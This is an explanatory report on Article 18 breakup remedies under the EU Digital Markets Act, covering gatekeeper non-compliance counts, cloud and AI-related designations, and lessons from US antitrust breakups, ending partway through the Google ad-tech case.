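# Breaking up AI and cloud companies under Article 18 of the EU Digital Markets Act

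## What Article 18 allows, and the steps to a remedy

Many large technology companies own a platform and also compete on it. An app store owner sells its own apps beside those of developers who depend on the store, and a cloud company may rent computing power to AI developers whose models rival its own. Such a company can favour itself, for instance by ranking its own products first or withholding technical access. A regulator can fine it, but a fine deters only if it exceeds what the company would lose by obeying. *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality* (Schrepel and de Boiscuillé, 2026) describes two fines against Apple for similar restrictions. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple €1.84 billion under EU antitrust law for stopping music-streaming apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 it fined Apple another €500 million, under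 a different law, for the same kind of rule across the whole App Store.

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), or Digital Markets Act (DMA). Article 18 lets the Commission impose behavioural or structural remedies on companies that break the Act repeatedly. A behavioural remedy governs a company's conduct without changing its ownership, such as an order to give rivals access to data. A structural remedy changes how a company is organised or what it owns. Functional separation is a milder structural remedy, in which the business stays in the group but runs at arm's length, with its own management and accounts. Divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of a business, is the strongest. As of December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission imposing any structural remedy under Article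 18.

The Act applies only to gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission has designated because their platforms are important and entrenched routes between businesses and customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it meets tests of size and reach:

- EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service on offer in at least three Member States;
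- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three years.

The Commission can still designate a company that falls below those thresholds after a market investigation. This is a formal inquiry into matters such as customer lock-in and vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of supply.

A gatekeeper's duties apply to the core platform services that the Commission names in its designation decision. The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not a separate kind. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), and none of the 23 was a cloud service or a virtual assistant. The European Commission's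 *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers on the same evaluation, raises concerns about gatekeepers favouring their own AI services and about AI developers' dependence on cloud computing to train and run their models.

### The conditions for a remedy

Article 18 applies only if a gatekeeper has systematically infringed one or more of the duties in Articles 5, 6 or 7 and has "maintained, strengthened or extended" its gatekeeper position. These articles contain the Act's substantive rules. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data across services without consent. It must also open its operating system to other companies' products, connect its messaging service with rival ones, and let businesses tell customers about offers elsewhere.

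Three non-compliance decisions within eight years are enough to establish systematic non-compliance. A non-compliance decision is the Commission's formal finding, under Article 29, that a gatekeeper has broken the Act. It orders the gatekeeper to stop and usually imposes a fine, but a decision without a fine also counts. The eight years are counted back from the day the Commission opens the Article 18 investigation. Under Recital 75, the decisions can concern different services and different duties, so a company could reach three with one decision each on its app store, search engine and browser. Article 18 does not require the Commission to wait for the company's appeals to end, although a decision that the courts annul would presumably no longer count.

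It is unclear whether fewer than three decisions would be enough. Article 18(3) provides that a gatekeeper "shall be deemed" systematically non-compliant after three, but it does not state that this is the only route. However, recital 75 mentions no other route, and a remedy based on two decisions would be open to an obvious challenge in court.

The condition about the company's position is easier to meet than it may look, because the company need not have grown. Under recital 75, the Commission should treat a gatekeeper as having maintained its position if it has kept its importance as a gateway despite enforcement. The company could try to rebut this with evidence that users and businesses had moved to rivals. The Commission would have to answer that evidence, because a recital guides how an article is read but is not itself binding.

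Even when a gatekeeper meets both conditions, the Commission may act but is not required to. One Member State can ask it to open an Article 18 investigation, but at least three are needed to request an investigation into a possible new gatekeeper. The State must supply evidence, and the Commission then has four months to examine the request and must publish its assessment.

### From opening to final decision

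The Commission opens the investigation with a formal decision. Within six months of the date in that decision, it must send the gatekeeper preliminary findings that explain whether it thinks the conditions are met and which remedies it considers necessary and proportionate. At the same time, or as soon as possible afterwards, it must publish a summary of the case and of those remedies so that competitors and customers can comment. The gatekeeper can see the Commission's file and has at least 14 days to reply. The Commission may base its final decision only on findings that the gatekeeper has had the chance to answer.

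The Commission must adopt its final decision within 12 months of opening the investigation, although Article 18 sets no consequence for missing the deadline. For an ordinary non-compliance decision, it need only "endeavour" to finish within 12 months. The Commission can extend its Article 18 deadlines on objective grounds by up to six months in total, so the investigation can last at most 18 months. Before adopting a remedy, the Commission also consults a committee of Member State representatives. It must take the committee's opinion into account and publish it, but need not follow it.

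A gatekeeper can try to end the case by offering commitments, which are promises about its services that the Commission makes legally binding. The Commission may consider the company's own tests of whether the commitments work in practice. If the Commission accepts them, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitments, if the facts change materially, if the company supplied wrong information or if the commitments prove ineffective. The European Union's adopted text allows commitments only in Article 18 proceedings. A gatekeeper in an ordinary non-compliance case can change its conduct and hope that the Commission drops the matter, but it cannot offer binding commitments, so it has one fewer way to keep its count of non-compliance decisions below three.

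Article 18 names one remedy, a temporary ban on mergers and acquisitions. The ban can cover any core platform services, other digital services or data-collecting services that the non-compliance has affected. It could cover the purchase of an AI start-up if the gatekeeper's infringements had distorted the start-up's market. However, the ban applies only to "concentrations" under EU merger law, which are broadly deals that bring lasting control over a business. It would not cover a minority investment without decisive influence, which is a common form of deal between cloud companies and AI developers.

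The Commission must review its remedies regularly, and after a new market investigation it can modify any that are not effective. This is a real safeguard for conduct rules but a much weaker one for a completed sale, because the Commission cannot easily restore the earlier ownership.

The gatekeeper can challenge the remedy before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice. Article 45 lets the judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only uphold a remedy or annul it, in whole or in part. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company facing a forced sale would almost certainly ask the court to freeze the order during the case. The case could take years. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the General Court had still not ruled in May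 2026 on challenges that Apple and Meta brought in 2023 against their designations.

### Fines, penalties and the remedial pyramid

The ordinary sanction for breaking the Act is a fine of up to 10% of the gatekeeper's worldwide turnover in the preceding year. The ceiling rises to 20% if the gatekeeper commits the same or a similar infringement on the same core platform service within eight years of an earlier decision. To enforce an order, the Commission can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €200 billion, the ceilings are €20 billion, €40 billion and about €27 million a day (€10 billion over a full year).

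Fines this large could exceed the profit from almost any infringement, which weakens the claim that fines cannot work. But the Commission bases the actual amount on the infringement's gravity, duration and recurrence, and Apple's €500 million fine was far below the maximum. A company that expects fines of that size may still find it cheaper to pay than to comply.

A second infringement can expose a gatekeeper to a fine of up to 20% if it resembles the earlier one and concerns the same service. Article 18 requires three non-compliance decisions, but they can involve different obligations and different services. A gatekeeper could therefore face a breakup investigation without ever having been liable to a fine of up to 20%. A gatekeeper that ignores an Article 18 order risks a further non-compliance decision, a fine of up to 10% and daily penalties.

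Bostoen and Vanwamel (2024, *Common Market Law Review*) arrange these tools as a "remedial pyramid". The base is the Act's standing duties, which work faster and are more prescriptive than antitrust remedies. The next level is regulatory dialogue, in which the Commission and the gatekeeper work out in detail what a duty requires, if necessary through a formal "specification" decision. Non-compliance proceedings come above that, and Article 18, at the top, lets the Commission impose remedies more forceful than those of EU competition law. Bostoen and Vanwamel advise the Commission to concentrate on the middle of the pyramid, especially dialogue, because the company knows far more than the regulator about how its systems work.

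By April 2026, the European Commission had opened four specification proceedings and seven non-compliance proceedings, and it described constant dialogue as its main method of enforcement. Its account of those proceedings mentions no investigation under Article 18.

### Why size alone cannot justify a breakup

Any remedy under Article 18 must be "proportionate and necessary to ensure effective compliance" with the Act. Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no equally effective measure would burden the company less, and the burden is not excessive for the benefit. The aim here is compliance with the Act's duties, and a company does not breach those duties by being large, dominating a concentrated market, or owning both a cloud business and an AI laboratory.

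Suppose a gatekeeper kept reserving key functions of its operating system for its own AI assistant despite three non-compliance decisions. To order a separation, the Commission would have to explain why access rules backed by daily penalties had failed or would fail, and how separating the assistant from the operating system would secure compliance. Selling the company's cloud business would not remedy that breach, however dominant that business was. The acquisition ban has a somewhat wider purpose, because the Commission can use it to "maintain or restore fairness and contestability" (contestability is rivals' ability to enter and challenge the gatekeeper). But the ban covers only services that the systematic non-compliance has affected.

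### What changed after the 2020 proposal

The Commission's December 2020 proposal treated structural remedies as a last resort. The Parliament and the Council removed that rule and loosened several other conditions.

| | Proposal of 2020 | Act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed | Three within five years | Three within eight years |
| Gatekeeper position | Further strengthened or extended | Maintained, strengthened or extended |
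| Structural remedies | Only if no behavioural remedy is equally effective, or if any equally effective one is more burdensome for the company | On the same terms as behavioural remedies |
| Temporary ban on acquisitions | No express provision | Express provision |
| Highest fine for repeating an infringement | 10% of turnover | 20% of worldwide turnover |
| Binding commitments | In ordinary and systematic cases | Only in systematic cases |

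The proposal's recitals went further than its articles, accepting changes to a company's existing structure only where there was a substantial risk that the non-compliance resulted from that structure. The legislature also removed this wording, which closely follows the EU's general antitrust rules, along with a passage that gave examples of structural remedies: legal, functional or structural separation, and the divestiture of all or part of a business. Neither Article 18 nor recital 75 mentions divestiture, but the power to impose "any" structural remedy is wide enough to include it, and nothing in the adopted wording suggests that the legislature meant to exclude it.

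The practical effect of the deletion is debatable. The Commission no longer has to prove, as a separate legal condition, that conduct rules would fall short. But the general principle of proportionality restores much of the old test, because a sale is not "necessary" if a less burdensome conduct rule would work equally well. The deletion most clearly helps the Commission when it has good reason to doubt that conduct rules will work but cannot show that the company's structure caused the infringements. Such a case would probably have failed under the proposal's recitals but could succeed under the adopted text. The three earlier decisions would themselves be evidence that orders about conduct had not been enough.

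### The dispute over the Act's legal basis

A company facing a forced sale might also challenge the Act itself. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and the DMA rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé argue that this basis is doubtful. The Court of Justice looks for a law's "centre of gravity", and in 2000 it annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because it was really a public-health measure presented as an internal-market one. They contend that the DMA is really competition law. Their main evidence is that the Commission's decisions against Apple and Meta used theories of harm long familiar from Article 102, the treaty's ban on abuse of a dominant position. Article 103, which covers putting competition rules into effect, gives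 Parliament only a consultative role and, in their view, could not support advance regulation of this kind either.

They add that harmonisation needs a plausible risk that national laws will diverge. Germany had a law on large digital platforms in 2021, but they did not consider the Greek and Belgian initiatives of the period comparable gatekeeper regimes. The Act has not ended divergence either, because German and Italian authorities still bring overlapping cases against the same companies.

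The legislature answers in recital 6, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, that national lawmakers had already adopted or proposed differing rules, and that the differences were fragmenting the market. The Commission makes the same case by contrasting one rulebook with as many as 27. The case law gives this answer some support. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé acknowledge that the Court allows the legislature wide discretion under Article 114, and that the EU used the same article for its telecoms code, which imposes advance duties on powerful operators alongside competition law. They reply that national regulators apply the telecoms code, while the Commission enforces both the DMA and Article 102. That is a fair point about overlapping powers, but it does little to show that the DMA fails to harmonise national rules. The Court also upheld EU price caps on mobile roaming under the predecessor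 of Article 114 in its 2010 *Vodafone* judgment, and price caps regulate market conduct at least as directly as the DMA does.

Article 1(5) also counts against their claim that the DMA has no mechanism for pre-empting national rules, because it forbids Member States to impose further obligations on gatekeepers for the purpose of keeping markets contestable and fair. Article 1(6) leaves room for national competition law, which is how the German cases continue. The DMA is still a harmonising law even though the harmonisation is incomplete, so the objection seems more likely to fail than succeed.

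The two-month deadline for challenging the Act directly has long passed. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé expect any challenge to come through a national court that refers the question to the Court of Justice. A gatekeeper can take a shorter route by challenging a decision against it and arguing in the same case that the underlying rule is unlawful. Apple has done this with Article 6(7), which requires it to open its operating systems to other companies' products and services. The European Commission listed that case as still pending in May 2026.

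## Counting infringements: which companies are near the threshold

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the gatekeeper closest to an Article 18 investigation, with two non-compliance decisions against it, one short of the threshold of three. Apple and Meta have one each, and the other four gatekeepers have none. The Commission adopted the first two decisions, against Apple and Meta, in April 2025. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the fines at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Commission adopted the two decisions against Alphabet on 23 July 2026, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

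| Gatekeeper | Duty broken | Service | Decision | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Article 6(5): no favouring of own services in ranking | Google Search | 23 July 2026 | €460 million | 28 months |
| Alphabet | Article 5(4): developers may steer users to outside offers | Google Play | 23 July 2026 | €430 million | 28 months |
| Apple | Article 5(4): developers may steer users to outside offers | App Store | April 2025 | €500 million | 13 months |
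| Meta | Article 5(2): no combining of personal data without valid consent | Facebook and Instagram | April 2025 | €200 million | 13 months |
| Amazon, Booking.com, ByteDance, Microsoft | None | – | – | – | – |

The times are measured from 25 March 2024, when the Commission opened all four cases. No later non-compliance decision was on public record as of early December 2026. Under the eight-year limit, the Apple and Meta decisions will count until April 2033 and the Alphabet decisions until July 2034.

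### What the Commission had to prove about Google Search

Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Commission turned this rule into a three-part test. Under the test, Alphabet breaks the rule if it offers a service that is distinct from the search engine and appears in or beside its results, other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and Alphabet treats its own service better.

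The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "distinct", since Google could argue that a box of hotel prices is simply a better search result. The Commission started from the legal definition of a search engine, a service that lets people query, in principle, all websites. A box becomes a separate service when users can filter and compare offers in it with a view to buying, or can do something unrelated to searching, such as translating a phrase or playing solitaire. The source of a box's content can also make it a separate service. Google fills its sports box mainly with data licensed from selected suppliers, so the Commission did not regard the box as the product of a web search.

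On this basis the Commission found that Google had favoured nine services, including shopping, flights, hotels, maps and translation. Because all nine are in one decision, they count only once under Article 18. Had the Commission split the case in two, with one decision on shopping and travel and another on sports, translation and games, Alphabet might already have three decisions against it. Alphabet would probably have challenged such a split as artificial, but the example shows how much the count depends on the way the Commission groups its findings into decisions.

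The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), also helps to explain why the case took 28 months. The Commission sent four requests for information in 2024 and issued its preliminary findings on 19 March 2025, almost a year after opening the case. It took another 16 months to reach a final decision. Alphabet's compliance report of March 2025 confirmed that the company had made no further changes to its measures since March 2024.

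The Commission ordered Alphabet to end the infringement within 60 days, to treat other companies' services in a fair and non-discriminatory way, and to explain how it would comply. The order lets Google decide much of how to do this. On the day of the decision, an industry coalition welcomed the finding in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but complained that the central issue of how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved. According to Rijo, the fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, while the maximum is 10%.

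### Whether the publisher case could be the third

Alphabet faces another case that could bring its infringements to three. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's "site reputation abuse" policy, which targets third-party material placed on a trusted website to exploit that site's ranking. Google's reviewers could manually demote the offending part of a site. News publishers complained that the policy also caught sponsored sections and product reviews, which are ordinary sources of income for them. The case concerns Article 6(5) and Article 6(12), which requires fair conditions of access for business users, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*. A finding of non-compliance with either article would count toward the threshold.

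Google has since changed the policy. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual demotions stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on 30 August 2026. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor its replacement. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* notes that the Commission had not said whether the change settled the case. There is no public record of a formal closure since.

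A third decision is therefore legally possible but looks unlikely on the present facts. Google's change does not by itself rule one out, since the Commission's 2025 decision against Meta concerned a "consent or pay" model that Meta had already revised in November 2024. The replacement policy could also cause new trouble, because Google may now treat the affected section as separate from the rest of the site and, over time, rank it on its own. A newspaper's review section could then lose the benefit of the paper's reputation and still fall in the results, only more slowly. But a regulator that has publicly welcomed a change will usually want evidence that the change has failed before issuing a decision.

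### How enforcement by dialogue keeps the count low

A company can avoid a decision even after a long period of disputed conduct. In the publisher case, Google introduced the policy in March 2024 and applied it in Europe for more than two years. If the Commission now closes the case, the count will stay at two and Alphabet will pay no fine for those years. Apple avoided a decision in a similar way in April 2025, when the Commission closed a case about browser choice on the iPhone after Apple changed its choice screens. The count includes only infringements that the Commission formally found, so the actual number may be far higher.

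The Commission decides whether to open a case, whether a promised change is good enough to close it, and, after three non-compliance decisions, whether to begin an Article 18 investigation. A gatekeeper with two decisions against it has a strong reason to settle the next case, so the companies most at risk of a breakup investigation are also the most likely to stop just short of a third decision. The threat of an investigation may be the most useful part of Article 18, because it can improve conduct without a remedy.

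There is a good case for working through dialogue. Bostoen and Vanwamel point to the company's superior knowledge, and the record since 2024 suggests that dialogue is also faster. The Commission took 28 months to reach its Search decision but completed two specification proceedings against Google in less than six. Dialogue also continues after a formal decision. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the Commission's review of the Act, reports that Meta agreed after its fine to offer users less personalised advertising without a subscription. Meta began presenting that choice in January 2026.

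On the other side, the same document reports that some respondents to the Commission's consultation thought enforcement was not firm or fast enough, and accused gatekeepers of malicious or merely formal compliance. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 30 April, warns that gatekeepers know more than regulators and disclose too little about their compliance measures. Bostoen and Vanwamel draw the opposite lesson from this imbalance, which is that a regulator that depends on a company's information may learn more by talking to it. But a regulator in that position is also less able to tell when the company is stalling.

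The Commission can discuss changes with a company and still adopt a non-compliance decision against it. It did this with Google in July 2026, while acknowledging that the company was already testing changes to Search and had made "substantial progress" on some of them. Doing this more often would preserve the benefits of dialogue while leaving a record that counts under Article 18. However, companies would have less reason to offer changes early, since an offer would no longer spare them a decision.

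### How the Act reaches generative AI

The Commission has not issued a non-compliance decision against any gatekeeper over an AI service. AI models are not a core platform service in their own right, so the Act's duties apply to them mainly through designated services such as a search engine or an operating system. In its resolution, the Parliament accepts that several existing duties, including those on fair ranking and access to data, can protect AI developers. It also warns that dependence on a few suppliers of computing power, advanced models and data could lock companies into one ecosystem. The Commission raised similar concerns in its review, and its staff are assessing how the rule on combining personal data applies to gatekeepers' new AI services.

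Google Search is the most likely source of an early test case. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places among its search results, and AI Mode is a version of Search that works more like a chatbot. The Commission made no finding about either in its July decision, but Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission is still discussing those proposals. The three-part test would fit some uses better than others. An AI answer that lets users compare hotels and start a booking resembles the boxes that the Commission has already found unlawful. A summary drawn from across the web looks more like a search result, and the Commission would also have to identify comparable rival services that Google ranks.

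The Commission has gone further with specification decisions. On 16 July 2026 it adopted two that bind Google. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) summarises both. One opens Android phones to rival AI assistants. Users must be able to wake the assistant of their choice by voice, as they can now with "Hey Google", and let it act inside other apps, for instance to book a taxi. The assistant must also be able to suggest replies in chat apps and answer questions about places the user has recently visited. Users should begin to benefit in July 2027.

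The other decision requires Google to share search data, such as what people look for and which results they choose, with competing search engines from January 2027. AI chatbots that offer search are also eligible. Google must share the same data it uses to improve its own search service, after anonymising it, and a formula governs the price. Google may first assess whether giving the data to a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks. This safeguard is reasonable, but Google could also use it to delay sharing.

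Neither decision adds to Alphabet's count, because specification proceedings do not assess whether a company has complied. But under Article 29, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision against a gatekeeper that fails to carry out specified measures, so a serious failure to share search data or open Android could lead to Alphabet's third such decision. That case would be easier to prove than the Search case was, because the Commission has already specified what Google must do. It would also concern AI directly, which matters for the choice of remedy.

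### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, but not for cloud computing. In November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, and on 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that it should designate both. EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) reports that AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU but do not meet the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission therefore relies on their entrenched customers, the high cost of switching and years of investment that rivals have not matched.

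The Commission's case for designation rests partly on AI. The Commission found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems. A customer that picks a cloud service for its AI models may then buy storage, databases and security from the same provider, and each purchase makes it harder to switch.

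The Commission had not designated AWS or Azure as gatekeepers by early December. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft and that the Commission planned to adopt it in November. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed Reuters sources still expected designation but that the Commission had confirmed nothing.

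Even after a cloud service is designated, it is uncertain how well the Act's duties would fit it, because the legislature wrote most of them with consumer platforms in mind. Some duties carry over easily. A cloud gatekeeper could not use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which would protect an AI developer that rents computing power from a rival, and customers would gain rights to move their data. The ban on self-preferencing is less useful, because it concerns ranking, and a cloud company can favour its own AI models through prices, early access to chips or technical integration. The Commission is running a separate investigation into whether the current duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud sector. If they cannot, there will be fewer infringements for the Commission to find, and Article 18 will be harder to use however concentrated the market becomes.

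### How soon a cloud company could face a remedy

A newly designated service has six months to comply. The Commission would then need three non-compliance decisions and an Article 18 investigation. The investigation should take 12 months. The table assumes designation in December 2026 and three parallel cases that open as soon as the duties apply. The fast column assumes each case takes 13 months, as the Apple and Meta cases did, and the slow column assumes 28 months, as in the Alphabet cases.

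| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties begin to apply | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Three non-compliance decisions | July 2028 | October 2029 |
| Final decision under Article 18 | July 2029 | October 2030 |

The earliest date for a remedy is therefore around mid-2029, and late 2030 is more realistic if cloud cases prove as complex as the one on Search. Both dates assume that all three cases end in a finding of non-compliance and that the Commission opens the Article 18 investigation immediately. The full six-month extension would move them to January 2030 and April 2031. If the Commission brought the three cases one after another, a remedy would arrive between September 2031 and June 2035. In any of these scenarios, a court could suspend the order. The estimates are also based on only four decisions, all from the Act's first years, and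 later cases could go faster once the courts have settled the main legal questions.

Decisions about a company's other services could shorten the wait. Amazon's marketplace and Microsoft's Windows have been subject to the Act since March 2024, so the Commission could open cases on them now, before the cloud duties apply. If three such cases moved at the fastest pace, it could issue an Article 18 decision in January 2029. But three infringements involving a marketplace would give the Commission little basis for ordering changes to a cloud business. At least some of the infringements would have to concern the cloud service or the way the company uses it to favour its other products.

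Alphabet could reach the threshold sooner. If the publisher case ended in an infringement finding after 13 to 28 months, its third infringement decision would come between December 2026 and March 2028, and an Article 18 decision could follow between December 2027 and March 2029. The three infringements would concern Search and Google Play, not Google's cloud business.

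## Choosing between a forced sale and conduct rules: the evidence from US cases

If the Commission issued three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper, it would have to choose a remedy with no earlier Article 18 case to guide it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Courts there broke up Standard Oil and approved the breakup of the telephone company AT&T, but since 2001 they have rejected breakups of Microsoft and Google.

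The main argument for a sale is that it changes incentives. A company that owns both an advertising exchange and the software that chooses between exchanges earns more when its own exchange wins. Selling the exchange removes that reason to favour it. But a sale does not create a competitor, and an exchange with a monopoly keeps that monopoly under a new owner. A sale can also destroy benefits of common ownership, such as shared engineering, and is hard to reverse.

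Conduct rules leave the incentive in place and limit how the company can act on it. They can start sooner than a forced sale, and a regulator can revise them if they fail. But someone must supervise the company for years, and the company may find new ways to achieve the same result.

### The breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T

In May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve Standard Oil, which then refined roughly two-thirds of the country's oil. The parent company had to hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its shareholders, leaving 34 separate companies. The split followed existing corporate boundaries, many of them regional, so nobody had to divide a refinery or find a buyer. However, at first the same shareholders owned all 34 companies, and competition between them developed slowly.

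The AT&T breakup separated local telephone networks, which rivals could not easily duplicate, from long-distance service and equipment manufacturing. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T used its local monopolies to shut out rivals in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982 and carried it out on 1 January 1984. It spun off its 22 local telephone companies, grouped into seven regional firms, and kept long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and most of its research arm, Bell Labs. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by 1996.

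The AT&T breakup still needed supervision. The agreement barred the regional companies from long-distance service and equipment manufacturing, and a federal judge, Harold Greene, handled requests for exemptions until Congress replaced the rules in 1996. The separation also did not last. In 2005 one of the regional companies, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

### What the studies of breakups found

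In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer tested whether the AT&T breakup helped or harmed innovation. They compared the change in telecommunications patenting with the change in other technologies over the same period. Total patenting by US inventors rose by 19% after the breakup, and companies outside AT&T's group, the Bell System, drove the increase. Bell's successor companies patented less, but their number of top inventions did not fall. This last result bears on the common objection that breaking up a large company will harm its research.

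The comparison helps rule out causes that affected patenting generally, but is less able to rule out changes specific to telecommunications, such as the spread of digital equipment and the regulatory reforms that began before 1984. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. The study is good evidence that this breakup did not damage innovation, and somewhat weaker evidence that the breakup alone caused the whole 19% rise.

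In an earlier antitrust settlement, in 1956, AT&T accepted a conduct rule requiring it to license its existing patents without royalties. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but they found no effect within the industry, where AT&T could still exclude competitors. Access to a dominant company's technology may therefore achieve little if that company also controls the route to customers.

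Robert Crandall is much more sceptical of breakups in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001). He reviewed the major cases under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, and found very few in which a structural remedy had demonstrably increased competition, raised output or lowered prices. He treated the AT&T breakup as the notable exception, but argued that a rule requiring local networks to give all long-distance companies equal access would have worked just as well.

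In *Unscrambling the Eggs* (2021), John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti (the Commission's chief competition economist from 2016 to 2019) dispute the common claim that breakups are too difficult or harmful to attempt. They point out that companies often sell or spin off divisions for their own reasons, and that authorities have successfully separated merged and dominant companies before.

These two positions are compatible, because Crandall asks mainly whether breakups improved markets and Kwoka and Valletti ask mainly whether they are feasible. Voluntary spin-offs are also limited evidence about forced ones, because a company that chooses to sell a division usually picks one that separates cleanly and has an incentive to help the buyer. Crandall's equal-access alternative assumes that a regulator could have made AT&T treat its rivals fairly while the company still profited from treating them unfairly.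 The 1956 settlement suggests this would have been difficult.

### Microsoft and the causation standard

In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for applications such as Office. A year later the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but vacated the breakup. The judge had not held a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy, had not adequately explained his choice, and had discussed the case privately with journalists. The appeals court had also rejected part of the liability ruling on which he had based the remedy.

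The court's reasoning on causation in the Microsoft case has shaped later cases. Microsoft had suppressed two young technologies, the Netscape browser and Java, that might have weakened Windows. Nobody could prove that either would have succeeded. To find a violation, the court required only that the conduct be reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly, because otherwise a monopolist could escape liability by crushing rivals early. For a breakup, it required "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the company's market power. It also noted that most earlier breakups had involved companies formed through mergers, whereas Microsoft had grown largely without them.

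In September 2001, the Justice Department gave up on breaking up Microsoft and settled for conduct rules. Those rules were due to expire in 2007 but lasted until 2011, mainly because Microsoft was slow to produce usable technical documents for rivals.

### Google Search

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to order Google to sell its Chrome browser and, if competition did not recover, possibly its Android operating system. He refused both requests on 2 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025).

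In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) applied the *Microsoft* standard and found that the evidence did not tie Google's dominance closely enough to its illegal contracts to justify a sale. He also found that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the contracts' restrictions. He considered a Chrome sale risky, partly because the browser depends on Google's wider infrastructure.

Generative AI influenced both parts of his decision. He thought that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for many years, which made him cautious about intervening in a changing market. He also wanted to prevent Google from securing AI distribution as it had secured search, so his ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app as well as Search and Chrome. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, but it can still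 pay for default placement.

The judgment lasts six years. Its terms took another three months to work out, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the final details is 95 pages long. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, an article on the ruling, argues that such orders turn judges into "quasi-regulators" who must continuously monitor compliance and its effects on competition.

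Both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The enforcers want the court to reverse the decision that lets Google share search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, more than six years after the Justice Department sued.

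### Google's advertising technology

The second Google case concerned the systems that sell advertising space on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to decide which advertisement fills a space, and an exchange auctions the space. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopolised both markets and illegally tied the two products together. She did not find that Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which gave it the original ad server, was anticompetitive in itself.

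The Justice Department proposed a breakup in stages. According to PPC Land (2026), Google would have had to sell AdX within 12 months and publish the code that makes DFP's final choice between bids. If competition had not returned after about three years, Google might have had to sell the rest of DFP. The department argued at trial that conduct rules would lead to endless litigation. Google offered new access and transparency rules instead of a breakup.

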